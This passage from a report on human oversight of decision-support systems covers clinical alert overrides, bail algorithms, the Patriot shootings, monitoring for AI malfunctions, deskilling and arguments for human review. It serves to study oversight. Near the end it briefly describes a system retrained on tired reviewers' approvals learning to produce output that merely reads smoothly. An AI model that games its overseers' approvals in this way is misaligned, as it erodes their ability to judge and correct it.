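These findings are compatible with those from Allegheny County. The county's score was wrong because it lacked facts that screeners could look up. The bail algorithm was working as designed, and judges generally decided from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes. The report contained useful facts that the algorithm ignored, but most judges used them badly. Extra information is necessary for a good override but clearly not sufficient.

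### Alert fatigue

Doctors override most of the warnings that prescribing software gives them about dangerous drug combinations, allergies and doses. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates for drug interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

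Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to alerts because so many are irrelevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become a habit, so that doctors also dismiss alerts that could have prevented harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more, than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and busy wards may differ in other ways, so it doesn't prove that the alerts were the cause.

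A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue or harm. At one academic medical centre, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. If only 8 of every 100 alerts matter, two doctors could each override 87, one after reading them all and following the 8 that matter, the other without reading any and dismissing about 7 of those 8.

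Override rates also vary with the patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 4% of the warnings in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Of the 882 overrides, 845 were for patients with recorded earlier use of such drugs. The clinicians may have reasoned that these patients had tolerated the drugs before. That is relevant evidence, but it doesn't show that continuing is safe.

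The medical centre withdrew its alerts and brought back a more selective set, 75% smaller, which doctors accepted better. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* (2024), a review, reports that doctors disagree about which alerts are safe to drop. It also describes a machine learning model that predicted with 91% to 96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override. A hospital could use such a model to silence those alerts, but it would also silence the important ones that tired doctors had been dismissing.

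### What pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results, which makes different tasks comparable. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

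The break-even condition predicts this pattern. When the AI is more accurate than the person, it produces many correct outputs for each wrong one, so overriding even a small share of the correct ones adds more errors than the person's corrections remove.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results were better where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. This division was not assigned at random across studies, so other differences between the studies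 may explain the better results.

These averages are only a rough guide. The second figure rests on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a small sample. Results differed enormously between studies, which covered everything from decisions to creative work, so a hospital can't use the average to predict what its own nurses will do. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which one is better.

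Still, researchers often don't compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone, which would help show whether overriding it helps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 87 of which compared clinicians with and without AI, and 76 of those favoured having the AI. But of 67 such studies on diagnosis, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. Without that figure, a hospital may learn that its doctors should have the software but not whether they should overrule it.

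### Overrides and fairness

Lawmakers also expect overseers to prevent discrimination. A correct override is harder to define here because people disagree about which outcome is fair, as in Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example. An experiment can at least show which way people shift the results.

The study of hiring and lending professionals that the EDPS cites is the European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 professionals each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these participants as an employee or borrower, and earned more if the people they chose performed well. Some professionals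 had no AI, some had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and others had a "fair" AI that left both out.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared. With the generic AI they favoured men, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

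The professionals still ignored much of the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either system. Their stated preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices as much with AI as without it. The right to override therefore allowed their own biases to affect the choices, as did the generic AI's bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to the algorithm, which fits the low rate of agreement but not the shift towards men.

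The direction of an error also affects whether people correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, which made the mark too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

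When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their own marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark with the "AI" label and 1.4 with the "colleague" label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Human review may therefore help a student less when software, rather than another teacher, has marked them too harshly.

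The effect is about a third of a mark out of ten, and the explanation is shaky. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent, but they also report that teachers on average rated even the harsh AI as less able than the colleague. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. The exercise was also unusually easy to check. We don't know whether reviewers of loans or benefits would show the same pattern, but it would matter a good deal if they did, because harsh errors are the ones that cost people money in those settings.

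### Rules for overriding

Organisations can regulate overrides by asking for written reasons, reviewing the records or requiring a second opinion. Each rule changes how often people override and may also change how well they choose.

Written reasons take time, and usually only the person who overrides has to write them, which encourages people to accept the machine's advice. Suppose the rule deters half of the triage nurse's overrides, good and bad alike, so that *c* falls to 25% and *w* to 2.5%. With the original aid, errors rise from 95 to 97.5, because the nurse's overrides were preventing slightly more errors than they caused. With the improved aid, errors fall from 59 to 39.5. Requiring reasons therefore helps where most overrides are mistakes and does harm where most are right, unless it deters weak overrides more than sound ones.

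The reasons people give for overriding may not be very informative. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) analyses an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 and had to pick a reason from a list. In 650 of the 742 cases, they picked repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient, which are reasons to wait rather than to disagree. Their free-text comments were more useful, with doctors explaining, for example, that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another doctor was responsible. An organisation could make a rule requiring reasons for overrides more neutral by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances, which would show whether anyone had looked at the evidence.

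Managers who review only overrides introduce a similar slant, because people can then blame the system for errors they make by following it but must take the blame alone for errors they make by overriding it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment on bail and finds that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. An earlier version suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. It also finds that judges followed the recommendations unevenly, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

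Public scrutiny can have the same effect as scrutiny from a manager. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have protected the judges more than the public.

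A fairer review would also cover accepted outputs. It would compare results rather than count overrides, since the best and worst bail judges overrode equally often. But results are often incomplete. If a reviewer cancels a benefits flag, the agency won't learn whether it had overpaid unless someone investigates anyway. Similarly, a court never learns whether a detained defendant would have appeared. Estimates of individual reviewers' performance are also imprecise. Even with hundreds of cases per judge on average, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably identify which ones.

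Override records can reveal faults in the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that went off because doctors had opened a patient's medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Training would not make doctors heed such an alert, so the hospital should fix it. Reviewers can also learn from the records. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment wanted to know when to override and whether their decisions had turned out well. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend giving them guidelines, a way to justify overrides, and data on their own performance and biases. The bail study suggests that guidelines should name the facts worth considering, because telling people to use their judgement would have encouraged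 the weaker judges to override as much as the better ones.

Second opinions can do more than the other rules because they block a larger share of bad overrides than of good ones. If an override takes effect only when a second nurse, equally skilled and working independently, agrees, the two will override 25% of the aid's errors (50% × 50%) but only 0.25% of its correct outputs (5% × 5%). With the original aid, errors fall to 77. With the improved aid, they fall from 20 to about 17, whereas overrides by a single nurse nearly tripled them. The second nurse only has to see the cases the first wants to override, which is 95 per 1,000 with the original aid, or about 16 hours' work.

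But real errors also become harder to correct. Since a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital might let one nurse overturn an all-clear but require two to cancel an alarm. The table shows the results for the original aid.

| Who can override | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 90 | 100 | 290 |
| One nurse | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 | 276 |
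| Two nurses who agree | 7.7 | 69.5 | 77 | 224 |
| One for all-clears, two for alarms | 5.2 | 108 | 113 | 213 |

The last rule produces the most errors but the smallest loss. Allegheny County's old rule was similarly one-sided, since a screener alone could order an investigation but needed a supervisor to dismiss a high-risk case. In the bail study, pretrial officers also needed a supervisor's approval to recommend departing from the algorithm, and nearly all of the departures they recommended were towards detention. Whether that tilt towards detention is sensible depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have come to court.

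As with the two checks of a biometric match, these gains depend on the two nurses judging independently. The second nurse should assess the patient before hearing the colleague's or the aid's conclusion, and should also see some patients whom nobody wants to reclassify, so that a request for a second assessment doesn't reveal that someone wants a change. A supervisor who fears blame may refuse every request to reclassify, which leaves the aid's errors uncorrected.

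## Failing safely: noticing that the system has gone wrong and falling back

An override corrects one output at a time, so it is little help when the whole system has gone wrong. If the triage aid stops receiving laboratory results, the hospital has to notice, stop relying on the aid and continue triage another way. The 2019 guidelines called for a fallback plan but specified few of the details.

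### What a safe failure looks like

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if, when it fails, it goes into the state that causes the least harm. A factory robot that loses its sensors, for example, should stop moving. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault, usually because a spare component takes over. Aircraft flight controls have to work this way because an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. *Graceful degradation* means that the system reduces its service in steps. The triage aid might switch from its full model to fixed rules and then, if the readings those rules need also fail, to a plain list of patients in order of arrival.

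The obvious fallback for a system that only gives advice is to stop giving it, which is safe only if people can decide without the advice. Suppose the hospital sees 200 patients a day. With the aid, nurses check 36 alarms, which takes six hours. Without it they have to assess all 200 patients, which takes about 33 hours, so the hospital needs three or four extra nurses that day. If it can't find them, patients wait, and switching off the aid may do more harm than the fault. The benefits agency can switch off its software more safely, since it can recover overpayments later.

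Staff must also be able to see when the advice has stopped. Suppose the aid fails to assess 100 of 1,000 patients, and 10 of those 100 are in danger. It would normally have raised an alarm for nine of those 10. If unassessed patients look the same on the screen as patients with an all-clear, the nurses will treat all 100 as safe, and misses will rise by nine, from 10 to 19. The screen should therefore show "not assessed" for these patients.

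### What happens when the person does nothing

People who are busy or unsure often do nothing, so designers have to decide what the system does when it gets no response. It can act only if the person approves (a consent rule) or act unless the person objects (a veto rule). These rules are close to levels 5 and 6 on the automation scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is right, *A* the loss from acting wrongly, and *B* the loss from failing to act when action was needed. If nobody responds, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A* under a veto rule and *pB* under a consent rule. The veto rule is better when

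*pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*.

Half of the triage aid's alarms are right, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, an unanswered alarm has an expected loss of 0.5 if it takes effect and 10 if it doesn't, so it should take effect unless a nurse cancels it. At the benefits agency, 90% of the flags are right. But if a wrongful demand for money is 20 times as bad as a delayed recovery (a loss of 1), an unanswered flag has an expected loss of 2 if the demand goes out and 0.9 if it doesn't. The agency should therefore send a demand only after a person approves it, even though its software is right far more often than the triage aid.

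These comparisons assume that the person knows which rule applies, but in one of the Patriot shootings of 2003 the officer in charge apparently did not know.

### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, thinks that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step. A missile battery has no safe state to fall back on, because holding fire may let a missile through and firing may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

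On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), published by the British Ministry of Defence, summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, partly because the jet did not reply to an electronic identification signal. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure. The cockpit did not display the fault, so the crew did not know they needed to follow the procedures for flying without a working transponder.

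The system therefore failed dangerously, because a fault on a friendly aircraft made the battery more likely to fire at it. A missing reply is still some evidence of an enemy missile, since enemy missiles never reply, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft also fail to reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the encrypted identification system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. If, say, 2% of the 41,000 coalition flights had not replied, there would have been 820 silent friendly flights compared with nine enemy missiles. The computer had to tell the two apart mainly by how they flew. The British inquiry found its criteria much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have.

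The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

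The British summary doesn't really support Jovchevski and colleagues' view of the Patriot shootings as cases of strong automation bias, at least for the Tornado. It describes a Patriot crew who had very little evidence against the classification and hardly any time to look for more.

Commanders then added a safeguard, which failed in the second shooting. In Hawley's account, they put the launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire until someone had taken a second look, but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently meaning only to prepare, and the system fired automatically. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot was killed. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation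 traced the accident to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Standby had kept Patriot from firing if the crew did nothing, but after the order to "ready", only a quick veto could have prevented the shot.

The Air Force next imposed a stricter fallback, withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Hawley argues that there is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is approaching, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so it is unknown what harm this fallback would have caused.

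The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because it engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas and probably stopped every one. But the Board considered largely automatic operation a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, misclassifying just one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile would produce about four errors for every nine real missiles. The Board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. More control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had a minute to decide and chose to fire. The crew also needed better information, and training that made them doubt the classification.

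### Physicians and a failing heart-sound AI

The Patriot crews had to judge a single output under extreme pressure. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether people notice a decline in an AI's accuracy over many cases when they can take their time. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students in Germany to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, and then made it less accurate in steps.

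The recordings came in four blocks of ten, which a pilot study had matched for difficulty. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, and the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing, and could then change their own. Their first answers showed how well physicians did unaided.

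| Block | AI correct | Physicians with AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60%, but below their unaided level |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50%, but below their unaided level |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The physicians failed the first test in block 1, where they would have scored 90% by copying the AI. They failed the second in the other three blocks. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, they caught many of the errors but still accepted about 42% of the answers.

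Only six physicians (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% did.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, the physicians who had judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, chance could explain a gap of this size in one block. The study is therefore better evidence that judging first failed to protect physicians than that it made them less accurate.

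Physicians could have noticed signs of the decline. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would disagree with it about 2.6 times in the first block, then 4.4, 5 and 8 times in the next three. But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, and the procedure did not include showing physicians the correct answers. Some of them seem to have blamed themselves. In the group that judged first, confidence in those first answers fell although their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI. Across both groups, confidence and trust fell by nearly the same amount overall, from 3.39 to 3.04 and from 3.40 to 3.03 on five-point scales, although Schlicker and colleagues describe confidence as falling faster.

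In real use, an AI's accuracy rarely drops from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be harder to notice. But a doctor with a patient in the room can check the AI's answer by looking for other symptoms or ordering a scan. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the wrong answers in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures.

### Monitoring across many cases

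Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can track changes across many patients. Their experiment didn't test this, but a change in the alarm rate is easier to distinguish from chance in a larger sample. Suppose the triage aid's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, so that alarms drop from 180 to 160 per 1,000 patients. A nurse who sees 100 patients would expect 18 alarms, give or take about four, and could not tell that the rate had fallen to 16%. Over 5,000 patients, the hospital would expect 900 alarms, give or take about 27, so a total of 800 would stand out.

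In general, if the normal rate is *p* and the new rate differs from it by *d*, the difference after *n* patients, measured in standard errors, is

*d* × √*n* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The hospital needs about 3,300 patients to reach three standard errors, a level that chance rarely produces. At 200 patients a day, that takes 17 days. A single nurse who sees 20 patients per shift would have to keep count for 166 shifts.

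Some faults show up much sooner in the data that go into the system. Before calculating a score, software can check whether values are missing, out of range, out of date or in the wrong unit. Allegheny County's screening tool at first ran with zeros in place of some families' histories. If 5% of families normally had no history and the figure jumped to 30%, the county would see about 24 such families instead of four on a day with 80 decisions. The British inquiry into the Tornado led to similar recommendations to check each aircraft's identification signal after take-off and to provide a cockpit warning for every way the transponder can fail.

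Drift measures compare recent inputs or outputs with those from a period when the system worked well. A common one is the population stability index, which sorts cases into groups and adds up

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

for each group, where *e* is the group's earlier share of cases and *a* is its present share. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats a total below 0.1 as stable. If the hospital looked only at the shares of alarms and all-clears, the fall from 18% to 16% would give an index of about 0.003. By that rule the aid would look perfectly stable while the number of missed patients tripled. The index can also rise when nothing is wrong, for example in a flu season that brings in sicker patients whom the aid assesses as well as ever. Drift measures are therefore good for deciding where to look, but they can't show whether the system is still accurate.

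To detect a rise in misses, the hospital needs outcome audits, which establish the true diagnoses of a random sample of patients. Normally about 1.2% of the aid's all-clears are wrong, and if misses triple, about 3.6% are. Suppose the hospital audits 150 all-clears a week and suspends the aid if five or more are wrong. This rule would detect the tripling within one week 62% of the time and within two weeks 86% of the time. It would also suspend an aid that was working normally in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. Lowering the limit to four would raise the chance of detection in the first week to 79%, but would cause about six needless suspensions a year.

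The hospital should set this limit in advance, because staff with a full waiting room will always have a reason to keep the aid running for another day. The right limit depends on how well the fallback performs. If rushed nurses working alone would miss 35% of the patients in danger, an aid that misses 30% is still worth having until more nurses arrive. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, physicians would have done better without the AI as soon as it fell to 60%. The hospital can also set a lower limit that triggers only an investigation or a switch to fixed rules, so that a mistaken trigger does less harm.

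A downtime procedure sets out what staff do when the aid is suspended, including who may switch it off at night, which extra nurses to call, and what rules to follow until they arrive. It should also cover the patients whom the aid assessed before anyone noticed the fault. If the fault went unnoticed for two weeks, the hospital would have seen 2,800 patients and missed 56 more than usual, and would have to look for them among about 2,350 patients given the all-clear. Staff can rehearse the procedure by switching off the aid during a quiet hour, which may reveal problems such as an out-of-date list of extra nurses.

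### Whether people can still take over

A downtime procedure works only if people can still do the job without the system. Bainbridge doubted that they could after years of only monitoring it, and a study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that people's skills may begin to decline within months.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (6.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval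 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall in detection rates. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had partly been luck.

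Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI in the second period, compared with 28.4% of examinations before they had any AI, though this difference could be due to chance. If lost skill were the whole explanation, one might have expected the AI to make up for more of it. A change in workload or patients would have affected examinations both with and without AI.

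A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 29.7% before the AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, but given the uncertainty, the true figure could have fallen to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors may have improved with practice over the two years or so they took part, which could hide some loss of skill.

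Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that permanently stops using AI, but much less so for one that needs a fallback, because staff in an unexpected shutdown are in the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI.

Sánchez's review of research on AI and clinical reasoning found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. People who train with AI from the start may never develop the skill, because the AI does the thinking that would have taught it to them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from deskilling. Refresher courses won't do much for people who never learned the skill.

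Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who mostly approve a system's output get less practice at seeking evidence and spotting anomalies, and so become worse at judging that output. Much of their evidence comes from programmers' own accounts of losing concentration and from people who used AI rather than supervised it, such as essay writers who showed less brain connectivity when they wrote with a language model. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet followed a group of overseers over time and measured whether their judgment declines.

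They also describe how poor oversight could make the system worse. If developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the system learns to produce smooth output. Something similar could happen to the triage aid if the supplier retrained it on the nurses' final decisions. Each time a nurse had accepted a wrong all-clear, the training data would record it as correct. The supplier should retrain it on audited outcomes instead.

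One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate what a search engine returns, whereas with an AI agent they authorise actions in a plan already under way. This reply is weaker for decision support, where people also evaluate what the system returns. But adaptation also requires feedback, and the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had none.

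### Practice, rotation and drills

Besides regular practice without AI, Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between aided and unaided versions of the same task. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The Polish study gives some reason for caution about rotation. Its doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, far more than most organisations would schedule. Their detection rate still fell, so if the AI was the cause, practice alone didn't prevent the loss.

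Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, feedback may matter more than the number of unaided cases. A hospital could show nurses how many patients in danger they found on their unaided shifts, compared with before the aid was introduced.

Drills can prepare people for a sudden failure, but they easily become routine. According to Hawley, the Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for relying on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley recommends training with difficult cases that stretch people's understanding of the system, and warns that simulators rarely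 reproduce the extreme situations where human skill matters most.

Organisations also tend to check the equipment more carefully than the people. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* reports that the US Army still assesses the readiness of Patriot units only by maintenance and equipment replacement. A hospital could test its nurses as well by making the aid gradually worse in a simulation, without warning them, and recording how many patients they assess before someone reports a problem. It could then measure how many patients in danger the nurses miss without the aid. The hospital needs that second figure to set its suspension limit, because it shows how bad the aid has to get before the nurses do better without it.

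## The argument for requiring a human, and who is responsible when oversight fails

Audits, drills and extra nurses cost money, and a hospital that pays for all of them may still find that its nurses make the aid's results worse. Whether anyone should insist on a human reviewer regardless depends on an argument that people rarely write out in full. It has five premises:

1. The system will make serious errors that testing cannot remove.
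2. A reviewer can recognise enough of those errors.
3. The reviewer will act on what they recognise.
4. The reviewer's corrections will outweigh the mistakes they add.
5. Someone answerable should decide matters of this weight.

The argument that a reviewer reduces harm depends on premises 1 to 4 all being true. Premise 5 could hold even if the reviewer never prevented an error.

### Whether a reviewer reduces harm

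Premise 1 is fairly safe for most high-stakes systems, because testing can't rule out rare errors. If the triage aid made no serious error in 3,000 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or one every five days at 200 patients a day. Some outputs are also right for most people but wrong for the person concerned. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. These errors weaken the objection that software keeps improving, so an organisation might do better to spend its money on testing and upgrades than on reviewers. However, premise 1 doesn't show that a person would find the errors.

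Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can provide the oversight these policies require. Like Bainbridge, Green objects that staff must check software that was chosen because it performs better than they do. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

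The best reply is that reviewers can help without being better than the software overall, as long as they have information it lacks, as the call screeners in Allegheny County did when the tool's inputs were wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency offers rougher evidence. Its MIDAS system accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. If the reviewers started with the same mix of accusations and kept every correct one, they must have cancelled about 94% of the wrong ones. However, they may have had different cases, and 44% is still a terrible error rate.

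Reviewers who recognise an error may still let it stand because they have a throughput target to meet or fear a reprimand. The software can also change how much a fact matters to them. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations in simulated cases. A judge might notice that a defendant looks after two children, but give this less weight than they would have without the score. Employers can remove some of these obstacles by changing the targets, the time allowed and the response to overrides, and an agency that hasn't done so can't rely on premise 3.

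The evidence against premise 4 is that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, and that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm. KMWorld concludes that nobody should put a human in the loop where this makes the system less accurate. Defenders of the premise can reply that the averages cover very different tasks, that some judges beat the algorithm, and that better rules for overriding can help. But these replies only show that review works under some conditions. A software upgrade could also suddenly make premise 4 false, as it did for the triage nurse.

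Premises 1 to 4 are therefore claims about a particular system, its reviewers and their working conditions. A law that requires human review of every high-risk system can't ensure that the premises hold for each one.

### Why someone should answer for the decision

Even if a program makes fewer errors than any available judge, and adding a judge would make the results worse, a defendant whom the program would detain may still want somebody to hear their side and explain the decision. Premise 5 is about this demand, and it doesn't depend on whether the program or the judge is more accurate.

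Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, human involvement in itself makes a decision more respectful, because software reduces people to data. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls this view "neo-Luddite". In the weak version, the person matters because of what they do, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting someone contest the decision. The weak version is easier to defend, because an officer who approves fifty strikes without reading them shows no one any respect, even though a human took part in each decision.

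A harder objection is that answerability doesn't require a reviewer for every case. The director who adopts a program could answer for all its decisions, as a minister answers for a tax formula. But a director can usually defend only the policy, and can't explain why a particular family should lose custody of a child. This matters much more when a decision involves weighing someone's circumstances than when it applies a fixed rule. Few people would feel wronged, for example, if software calculated their tax without human review.

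A hospital that keeps a nurse in triage so that a person is answerable for each decision may also have to accept more errors, because the nurse can add to the triage aid's errors. If so, patients might reasonably prefer the software. Experiments can measure how many errors the nurse adds, but they can't settle whether answerability justifies them. A hospital that relies on premise 5 must also give the nurse time to consider each patient, because someone who hasn't considered a case can't give reasons for the decision.

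### Nine possible roles

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely specify what they want the human to do, and list nine roles a person might serve. They also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for software's weaknesses and assume that the strengths of both will simply combine.

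| Role | What the person is there for |
|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, adapt outputs to individual cases or counter bias |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | To protect the dignity of those affected |
| Accountability | To bear liability or blame |
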